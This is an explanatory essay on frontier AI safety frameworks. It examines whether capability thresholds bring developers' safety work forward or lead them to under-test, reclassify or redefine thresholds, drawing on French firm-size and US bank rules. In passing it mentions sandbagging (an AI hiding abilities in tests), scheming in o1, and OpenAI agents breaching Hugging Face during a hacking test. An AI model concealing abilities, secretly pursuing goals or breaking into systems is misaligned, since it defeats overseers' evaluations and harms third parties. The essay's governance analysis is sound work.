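# How AI developers' effort and safety investment change around capability thresholds

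## Capability thresholds and what they oblige developers to do

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers obligations for its developer. The ability might be helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing the work of AI researchers. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models set these thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that pairs each threshold with safeguards. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, access limits, and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters.

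The core of a framework is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the matching safeguards were already in place. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not supply at once, the company promised to keep the risk down by other means until it could.

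That last provision exists because safeguards take time to build, and a model may be ready before they are. A developer that starts too early spends money on protections it does not yet need, while one that starts too late either releases a dangerous model or has to hold back a finished one. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, presents the if-then structure as a way to avoid both errors. The evidence on whether developers time their work this way goes back only to 2023.

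### The frameworks and their dates

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its policy that September. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind (2024) followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. That month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such protocols, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

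The three oldest frameworks have all changed since. The dates below come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's list of versions, and OpenAI's documents, including its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer | First version | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
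| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

OpenAI's row may get longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was on the way. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

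The twelve frameworks share vocabulary but differ in what they commit developers to do. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and all twelve include some deployment safeguard. Only seven commit the developer to eliciting a model's full abilities during testing, which is a serious gap because every other commitment depends on the test results. These counts describe the policies as of December 2025, before Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026.

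### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

Laws and policies also use other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model. This is easy to measure, but *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) explains that it is a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky models with less computing power and some very large models are harmless. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter. A risk threshold would set an acceptable probability for a given harm, as aviation regulators do for failures per flight hour, but AI has no comparable history of failures from which to estimate such probabilities. Revenue thresholds apply to companies rather than models, usually to exempt small firms, which Anthropic also supports in its own advice on regulation.

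A company knows how much computing power a training run will use before the run starts, so it can plan to stop just below a legal compute threshold. Outsiders could then look for bunching, an unusual number of models just below the threshold. With a capability threshold, nobody knows in advance exactly where a model will fall. To stay under one, a developer could hold back training, but it could also test less thoroughly or interpret an ambiguous result as below the threshold. Counting models would not reveal either of these last two responses.

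### From a test result to an obligation

An evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field. Frontier developers set an early warning threshold below the real one, so that they know a model is getting close before it fails the final evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about this. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and defines "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level.

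If a model's measured ability can rise by at most *g* a month and the developer tests every *m* months, the alert needs a buffer of at least *g* × *m* below the threshold. Otherwise, a model could pass both between two tests. If the developer starts building safeguards only when a test trips the alert, and building them takes *s* months, the buffer grows to *g* × (*m* + *s*). Google DeepMind's definition covers only the interval between tests. The allowance for building time is an inference from the need to have safeguards ready by the threshold. The company does provide for more frequent tests, or a different alert, if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

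But nobody has good values for *g*. Anthropic's first policy prescribed a sixfold buffer and set aside 1 per cent of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 and conceded that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to fix the buffer with confidence. Developers also have some discretion after an alert. When a model triggers one, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the threshold and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert.

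Under-elicitation is testing that fails, by design or neglect, to bring out all that a model can do, which can make a capable model look weak. Testers might give the model no tools or too little time to reason, or they might test a version trained to refuse. To avoid this, Google DeepMind tries to add the software and computing power that a real user might add. For AI research capabilities, it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the tests, because it reasons that no outsider will work harder than it does at speeding up its own research.

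A developer can still release a model that reaches the threshold if, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. At this stage, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

A developer's obligations after a model crosses a threshold depend on the framework and the level. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. For misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on use only before external release. Security of the weights is also relevant to further development, but the company may judge its existing security adequate. Training could therefore continue at full speed after a model crosses Google DeepMind's biological threshold, with only the release date affected. Meta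 promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level and no mitigation works. In Anthropic's current policy, the firmest promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

### Help with biological weapons, from threat model to safeguard

The biological threshold is the easiest to follow from start to finish, because most developers have one and METR lists their wordings side by side.

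Setting a capability threshold begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Analysts start from an outcome, such as the release of a pathogen, and work back through the steps that lead to it. At each step, they ask who lacks the necessary skill and whether a model could provide it. Meta, for instance, describes small groups with low or moderate skill learning to carry out complex laboratory protocols. Analysts worry less about states, which can hire experts, than about people who have so far been kept out by the difficulty of the work.

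The threshold expresses that worry as a level of ability. Anthropic's covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the model adds to expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. All three define uplift, the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. None of them includes a number, so two honest teams could disagree about whether the same results meet the threshold.

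Early signs that a model is nearing a threshold come from cheaper tests, such as written questions on laboratory work, and from results just below the threshold. OpenAI rated its models o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to produce known threats. It later described pre-safeguard versions of another system, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. A developer following its own framework would already be building safeguards at that point.

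Anthropic's fuller test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined several kinds of evidence. In uplift trials, novices attempted tasks with the model's help. Other tests had the model automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and the company also ran LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Uplift trials come closest to the definition, but they need recruits, controls and weeks of work. Question sets take hours, but they measure knowledge, and a person who knows the answers can still fail at the lab work.

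People inside the company then decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on most risk assessments and the plans that depend on them. They inform the board and a separate trust afterwards. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A developer that cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold can apply the safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary activation. The date of a crossing therefore depends partly on how cautious the developer is.

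Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold, called ASL-3, include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security. Google DeepMind recommends "security level 2+", with measures such as background checks, insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. It doesn't recommend a higher level because the amateurs who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

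Anthropic's next threshold covers models that could replace one of the few specialists in the world able to design novel weapons. Once a model reaches it, the company recommends that the whole industry protect model weights to roughly level 4 on the security scale of the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

### What could change at a threshold

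Safety investment means the staff, computing power, money and calendar time that a developer uses to reduce a model's risks. Development effort means the same resources used to make models more capable. No company's accounts list either one separately, so the evidence has to come from five quantities that outsiders can sometimes see.

Safety staff are people whose main job is to study, test or reduce risks. Safety computing power is the computing used for safety research, evaluations and ongoing monitoring. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, which is large if it applies to all the company's computing and modest if it applies to a single training run. Testing time is the time between evaluators receiving a nearly final model and its release. A release date is informative only when compared with an earlier plan or the usual gap between models. Speed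 of training covers both pre-training, the long first stage on large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A developer can slow or interrupt either stage.

The line between safety work and product work is blurry. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably both reduces risk and improves the product. The number of safety staff can also rise while their share of the company falls. If a company grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 and its safety staff grows from 100 to 150, the safety share drops from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

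If thresholds prompt developers to start safety work earlier, the staff, computing power or testing devoted to safety should increase before a model crosses the threshold, and by more than the company's general growth would explain. A jump when the model crosses would suggest that the developer waited until the obligation took effect. After the crossing, spending might fall as the company treats the safeguards as finished and moves people to other work. No change at all would be the hardest result to interpret, because the developer might have ignored the threshold, prepared long before, or changed it before reaching it.

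Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safety and security measures before models reach critical levels, as part of ordinary development. Its spending on these measures is therefore likely to rise gradually rather than jump at the threshold, even if the threshold matters a great deal.

### Why cause is hard to show

Showing that a threshold changed a developer's behaviour requires knowing what the same developer would have done without it. Better models bring more revenue, more users, more attackers and more attention from governments, and each of these is a reason to spend on safety whatever the framework requires. With hundreds of crossings, researchers could separate these influences statistically, but there have been only a handful, at a few companies, and even their number is uncertain. In November 2026 the Swedish news site Techkoll relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic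 had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing, but the Techkoll article, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), is an AI-written summary and weak evidence for the details.

The developer decides when a threshold counts as crossed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion "last night", based on a few days of internal tests and the judgement of experts. Astra may have had the same abilities for some time before anyone measured them. Any comparison of spending before and after 7 August is therefore centred on an announcement, which a developer can prepare for in advance.

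Incidents also make it harder to tell why developers change their safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI began rewriting its framework a month later. Constantin's article linked the rewrite to the breach in its headline and to Astra approaching the critical threshold in its summary. Both may be right. An incident-triggered change would count against the idea that thresholds drive safety work, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell that August how much of the response was due to each cause.

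Most of the figures also come from the companies whose reputations they affect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards at each stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release. It is useful as a list of what OpenAI claims to do, but it cannot show whether OpenAI would have done less without a framework.

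Goals with dates fixed in advance are somewhat better evidence, because a missed deadline would be visible. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target date of 1 January 2027 for becoming at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological filters as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with reward programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

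## The view that thresholds bring safety work forward

Several designers of frontier safety frameworks expected the frameworks to affect both the timing and the amount of developers' safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, explained the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer that forecasts its future models' abilities can turn an if-then commitment into a schedule. If it expects a dangerous ability in *N* years, it has *N* years to build filters that users cannot get around and strong enough security to prevent theft, and it can staff that work accordingly.

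METR, then called ARC Evals, had made a similar case a year earlier in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). To write such a policy, a company has to name the abilities that would be too dangerous, the improvements it would then need and the most important tests. METR wrote that a policy "commits an AI developer to succeed at these protective measures" if the developer wants to keep building more capable models. A company with only a general principle of caution can go years without deciding what its present protections could not handle.

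Developers have described the same effect at their own companies. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive advised other companies to make the policy's protocols requirements for products and research. He said staff should expect a missed safety deadline to affect the company's ability to train models and "ship products on time" (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Anthropic later called this an "internal forcing function", meaning a rule that makes people act sooner than they otherwise would.

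Put as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer expects one of its models to reach the threshold.
2. The safeguards take a long time to build, so a developer that waits for the crossing will be late.
3. The developer cannot release the model without them.
4. Therefore the developer starts building before the model reaches the threshold.

Advocates never claimed that voluntary thresholds would be enough by themselves. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. Karnofsky hoped companies would try out the tests and safeguards, and governments would then require the ones that worked. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the underlying thinking, also argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary action "isn't enough" and that company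 policies would make regulation easier to write. Thresholds could still bring safety work forward even if that regulation never comes.

### How well the premises hold

Anthropic expected to cross its biological threshold. In early 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's models were approaching the level that calls for ASL-3 safeguards and that "we may actually hit that this year" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The company activated those safeguards in May.

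Other developers may not share that expectation, and advocates designed if-then commitments so that they don't have to. The Carnegie Endowment paper presents the commitment as a compromise between people who think the dangerous ability is close and people who think it may never come. The doubters can sign because they expect to pay for little more than evaluations. But a developer that signs for that reason has no reason to build safeguards early, so the commitment does less to bring safety work forward at the companies that take the risk least seriously.

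The premise about building time has better support. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) lists the work it took Anthropic to block dangerous answers about weapons. Engineers had to fit classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided on requests for exemptions, and got partner companies to run the same classifiers on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

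Some safeguards take so long to build that starting early does not help. Anthropic's staff understood the next levels of the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or making a similar sacrifice. Anthropic's own review of the policy cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security is "currently not possible". The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared, and the remaining options seemed to be long shots and ordinary gradual improvement. Karnofsky concluded that a goal speeds up work when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he would expect to run a faster race by chasing his personal record than by chasing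 the world record.

The weakest premise of this view is that thresholds block release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its abilities outran its safety procedures. But the idea included an exception from the start. METR suggested a developer might continue scaling if the risk from other companies' scaling was unacceptably high and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk. The developer would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

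Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), describe how the exception to Anthropic's promise to pause widened from an "extreme emergency" in the first version to a case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even before Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, they thought it unlikely that the company would pause. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company free to rewrite a promise at any time has not committed itself to anything. The same critic reported that Anthropic employees had often described the policy as binding, so at least some of them seem to have believed in it.

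Karnofsky thinks thresholds do not need an ironclad promise to bring safety work forward. He argues that companies will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they have publicly linked to safety. In his experience at Anthropic, most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the leadership supported a public goal. Anyone who endangered that goal met resistance, and the matter might go to senior managers. This shared knowledge also solves a coordination problem that the threat of a halt does not, because robust filters need help from many departments and fail if a few treat the work as optional.

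Some evidence suggests that work did start early. In his 2023 remarks, about eighteen months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, Amodei said that several teams had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards before the models arrived. These teams worked on security, trust and safety, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability (studying a model's inner workings). This fits the argument, but he gave no numbers, and a fast-growing company would have hired in those fields anyway.

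Karnofsky addresses more directly what would have happened otherwise. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its filters as hard to get around without a policy very similar to the one it had, and that researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of that policy. He led the rewriting of the policy and has an interest in its reputation. But he also writes that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort, which he would probably have left out if he were only protecting that reputation. His evidence covers only one threshold at one company.

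### When a developer should be ready

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on belief in the promise. Suppose each week that a model is ready before its safeguards costs the developer *d*, mostly in lost sales, and each week that the safeguards are ready before the model costs *e*, in staff and computing power that could have been used elsewhere. The developer does not know when a model will cross the threshold, but it can put a probability on each date.

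Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold by the planned readiness date. Postponing that date by a week saves *e* if no model has crossed yet and loses *d* if one has. Postponing is worthwhile until the expected loss equals the expected saving, which happens when *pd* = (1 − *p*)*e*, or *p* = *e*/(*d* + *e*). If a week of lateness is nine times as bad as a week of earliness, so that *d* = 9*e*, the developer should be ready by the date when the chance of a crossing reaches 10 per cent.

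Now suppose the developer sees an 80 per cent chance that it will avoid the consequences of being late by rewriting the rule, using an exception or releasing the model anyway. The expected loss from being a week late falls to a fifth of 9*e*, or 1.8*e*, and *p* rises to 1/2.8, about 36 per cent. If a crossing is equally likely at any time over the next 20 months, the best readiness date moves from month 2 to about month 7.

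| Chance of being let off | Expected cost of a week's lateness | Chance that a model has crossed by the readiness date | Best readiness date | Average delay if the safeguards are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9*e* | 10% | month 2.0 | 1.0 months |
| 50% | 4.5*e* | 18% | month 3.6 | 1.8 months |
| 80% | 1.8*e* | 36% | month 7.1 | 3.6 months |
| 95% | 0.45*e* | 69% | month 13.8 | 6.9 months |

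Moderate doubt about the promise delays the safeguards only a little. A developer that sees a 50 per cent chance of being let off still plans to have them ready in the fourth month, but the planned date gets later quickly as that chance nears certainty. If the safeguards take eight months to build, a developer that fully believes the promise starts six months before the 20-month period begins, while one that sees an 80 per cent chance of being let off starts only about one month before.

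Karnofsky's point about embarrassment can be added to the same formula. Suppose missing a public goal does the developer reputational damage equivalent to 3*e* a week, whether or not anyone enforces the halt. With an 80 per cent chance that the halt isn't enforced, the expected cost of lateness rises from 1.8*e* to 4.8*e* a week, and the best readiness date moves earlier, from month 7 to about month 3.4. A goal with no halt attached can recover much of the lost effect, provided that outsiders notice the failure and the company cares.

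Belief in the promise also matters more when the crossing date is hard to predict. If the crossing were certain to fall within a four-month window instead of a 20-month one, the same loss of belief would delay readiness by only about one month. In practice, the date is very uncertain. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and could not always tell whether a model had passed one, even after testing it.

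The calculation treats the threshold and the crossing date as fixed, although a real developer might redefine the threshold or postpone crossing it. It also assumes that each week of lateness costs the same. Strong competition would probably raise *d*, because customers can leave while a model is delayed, but it could also make the developer more confident that it will be able to avoid keeping its promise.

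### How thresholds can narrow safety work

Even if a threshold brings safety work forward, it may be the wrong kind of work. Karnofsky warns that when the people who have to carry out a safeguard find it unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the bar was much lower. Karnofsky considers the higher bar unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the lower one even without some of its most prominent new controls. A team that disagrees about what a standard requires can work hard on a few visible measures without anyone knowing how much they improve security.

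More precise thresholds would leave less room for this. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one. Such a list would make companies easier to compare and could give earlier warning. But developers would still be tempted to work towards the test, and the list might give them more tests to work towards.

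A better protection is to judge safeguards by whether attackers can defeat them. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a procedure in which a red team, perhaps from outside the company, certifies a safeguard only after trying and failing to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. Explaining safeguards in writing can also help. Karnofsky found that writing a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards made it much easier for Anthropic to see where they were weakest.

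Thresholds may also draw people away from risks that have no threshold. Anthropic put much of its security effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave its network. Karnofsky worries that this left less effort for "unsexy" security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. He has the same worry about the filters, because a model that strongly resists misuse on a few topics may be less valuable than one that resists it moderately well on many.

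This objection depends on where the extra effort comes from. If a company enlarges its safety budget because of a threshold, work on other risks need not suffer, but if the budget is fixed, time that engineers spend improving a biological filter is taken from other work. Karnofsky's worry about underinvestment suggests that Anthropic's security teams faced at least some of this tradeoff, though he gives no figures.

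The usual reply is to add thresholds for the missing risks. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six future capabilities that might deserve advance preparation. Some safeguards also cover several dangers at once, including ones nobody has identified yet. The Carnegie Endowment paper's main example is strong security for model weights. But that paper also concedes that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because there may be no single ability to watch for. Developers also can't write a threshold for a risk until someone notices it. Pistillo points out that OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, although testers later found signs of that ability in the company's o1 model.

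Critics who consider this flaw fundamental would start from a different approach. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argues that such policies will do harm by default and proposes rebuilding them on established methods of risk management. Pistillo mentions structured surveys of experts as one way to find risks that the frameworks have missed. These methods would widen the search for risks, but a company would still have to decide which ones get people and money by a certain date, and thresholds do set a deadline for some of them.

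Safety investment could also stall once a company meets the standard. In the calculation above, the losses from being late give a developer a reason to finish its safeguards but not to improve them afterwards. The loss of urgency at Anthropic after ASL-3 looks like an example, although Karnofsky attributes it to the impossible goals that came next rather than to satisfaction with the work already done. Anthropic says it has been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them. Karnofsky gives one reason they might at least not weaken. When staff propose loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain the change in its next public report.

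With its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic has tried to create a series of achievable goals, which would keep up more pressure than a single distant one. Williams and Freund note that the company also promised in version 3.0 to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep improving between thresholds, but only if a competitor develops better safeguards first. Williams and Freund suggest also committing to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, which would not depend on competitors. Version 3.0 did not include such a commitment.

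## The view that developers adjust the threshold or stay under it

Besides building its safeguards early, a developer can avoid the cost of a threshold by keeping all its models below it or by making sure that nobody records a crossing. Sceptics of frontier safety frameworks expect companies to try this first. They point out that the same company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and pays for the safeguards. Strong safeguards take months of work in many departments, while a few people can quickly change a test or reword a policy. They argue that if the safeguards are expensive enough, a company under commercial pressure will change what it measures or promises before it makes its models any safer.

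The frameworks leave developers plenty of room to adjust a threshold or stay under it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, though. Because the scores rate only documents, they are evidence that a company could get round a threshold unnoticed, not that any company has done so.

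### Ways to avoid a threshold

A developer can keep a model just under a capability threshold by stopping training early, leaving dangerous material out of the training data or building a smaller model than it could afford. This is the only way of avoiding a threshold that makes the model itself less dangerous. If the threshold is in the right place, a developer that stays below it has done what the public wanted. But the dangerous ability may be hard to separate from a profitable one, since a model that can guide a novice through laboratory work is also useful to honest biologists.

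Under-elicitation lowers a model's score without changing the model. Even if a model has all the tools and time it needs, the result can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model completes one step of a dangerous task 30 per cent of the time. A tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and a malicious user who can recognise a success will keep trying. Two testers who both describe their methods honestly could therefore report opposite results for the same model.

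A company can stay under a threshold without cheating, by ending elicitation (the work of drawing out a model's abilities) early. More elicitation can uncover abilities but cannot remove any that testers have already found. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for explaining how it elicits abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75 per cent each. Five of the twelve companies scored zero because their frameworks showed no awareness that testers should match what a real attacker could do. The best evidence of under-elicitation would come from an outside team that tried harder and found more, but no company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Some researchers also worry that a low test result could come from sandbagging, in which an AI system conceals its abilities during a test, rather than from the developer's choices.

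Even after thorough testing, a company can decide that an ambiguous result means the threshold has not been reached. Few thresholds include a number, and eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 per cent or less on that criterion. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more exact. It is a generational improvement in models, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. People would still have to agree on what counts as equivalent progress, and the company could not confirm that it had crossed the threshold until the faster pace had lasted for months. It is also often unclear who has the final say, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

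Companies can also redefine the threshold, and several have revised their frameworks since 2023. Some revisions correct real mistakes. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a weakened commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The threshold can shift even without a revision, because several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If competitors release more dangerous models, the same model counts as adding less risk.

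A developer can change what a threshold applies to by splitting or renaming a product. It might release a restricted version while its own staff use the full one, sell the model separately from the tools that make it dangerous, or present a stronger model as an update to one it has already assessed. Google DeepMind, for example, requires misuse safeguards only before external release, so they don't have to be in place for a version used internally. American bank regulators face the same problem with a rule that starts at $10 billion in assets. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, note that the rule prevents a holding company from escaping it by dividing itself into banks that are each below the limit. AI frameworks would similarly need to define which versions and tools count together.

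### Why a fixed threshold deters small steps

Suppose each point of capability earns a developer $10 million, and crossing the threshold costs $30 million in safeguards, testing and delay. A model one point above the threshold earns $10 million more than one just below it but leaves the developer $20 million worse off. The developer breaks even at three points above the threshold. More generally, if each point is worth *v* and crossing costs *C*, the developer does better by staying just below the threshold if its model would otherwise be less than *C*/*v* points above it.

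| Points above the threshold | Extra earnings | Net result of crossing, compared with staying just below | Saving if the developer records "not reached" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | −$20 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $20 million | −$10 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| 5 | $50 million | +$20 million | $30 million |
| 20 | $200 million | +$170 million | $30 million |

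The effect depends on how much each new model improves on the last. If models improve by 5 points at a time and the previous one was equally likely to be anywhere in the 5 points below the threshold, the next has a 60 per cent chance of landing in the 3-point zone where crossing isn't worthwhile. With 20-point improvements (and a previous model equally likely to be anywhere in the 20 points below), the corresponding chance is 15 per cent. The threshold therefore discourages minor updates but hardly affects a developer whose next model is a large advance.

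It may also encourage the developer to save up several small improvements and cross the threshold in one jump. That would undermine early warning, because an alert set a little below the threshold only helps if some model's capabilities fall between the two.

The last column of the table shows why a developer might then be tempted to misclassify its model instead. A developer whose model is 20 points above the threshold would lose $200 million in earnings by holding it back, so it won't. But it can save $30 million by recording the model as below the threshold. If outsiders have a probability *q* of discovering this and discovery would cost the company *L*, misclassification pays whenever *qL* is less than $30 million. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, only a loss of more than $300 million would deter it. Discovery presumably becomes more likely as the model gets further above the threshold,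 so the temptation is probably greatest for models that are clearly worth releasing but close enough to the threshold that the result is open to dispute.

This assumes that crossing the threshold costs a fixed amount. But some safeguards, such as filters that screen every request, cost more as use grows. A developer with many customers would therefore save more by keeping a model officially below the threshold, however capable the model is.

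### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied how this threshold affects firm size, using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law. In France, they found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above.

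In their model, the pattern comes from differences in managers' ability. Better managers run larger firms. A firm that would otherwise grow only slightly past the limit stays at 49 employees, while a more productive firm jumps well past it. In one worked example, with a 1 per cent tax on labour and a small fixed cost, the smallest firm that chooses to cross has 60 employees. They estimated from the actual distribution of firm sizes that the French rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. Most of this cost rises with each worker, so firms that cross also stay smaller than they otherwise would.

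Garicano and colleagues put the total welfare loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, given how rigid French wages are. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size‐dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, estimated that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent. The wide gap between these estimates suggests that the bulge is better evidence of avoidance than of its cost to the economy.

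Many of the firms may have been larger than they declared. The peak at 49 appears in the headcounts on employers' tax returns. It disappeared when Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt firm size from social security records, which cover each employee's pay and hours and are hard to manipulate. The legal count depended on details of contracts that neither workers nor unions could obtain, and false declarations went practically unpunished. Firms set up works councils and profit-sharing schemes according to the size they declared, even when the more accurate figure was higher.

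This is a more worrying precedent for AI than a firm that refuses to hire a fiftieth worker. The obligation depended on how many workers a firm declared, so a firm could keep growing while it declared 49.

### American banks below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to a new consumer regulator, a cap on debit-card fees and annual stress tests. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a New York Fed analysis published on Liberty Street Economics, compared roughly five years before the Act with five years after. Among quarterly observations of banks between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 to 77 per cent. The analysis found no such shift among banks between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just below the threshold also became less likely to cross it and stay above it for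 a year. They did so in 25 of 167 cases (about 15 per cent) before the Act and 16 of 217 (about 7 per cent) after.

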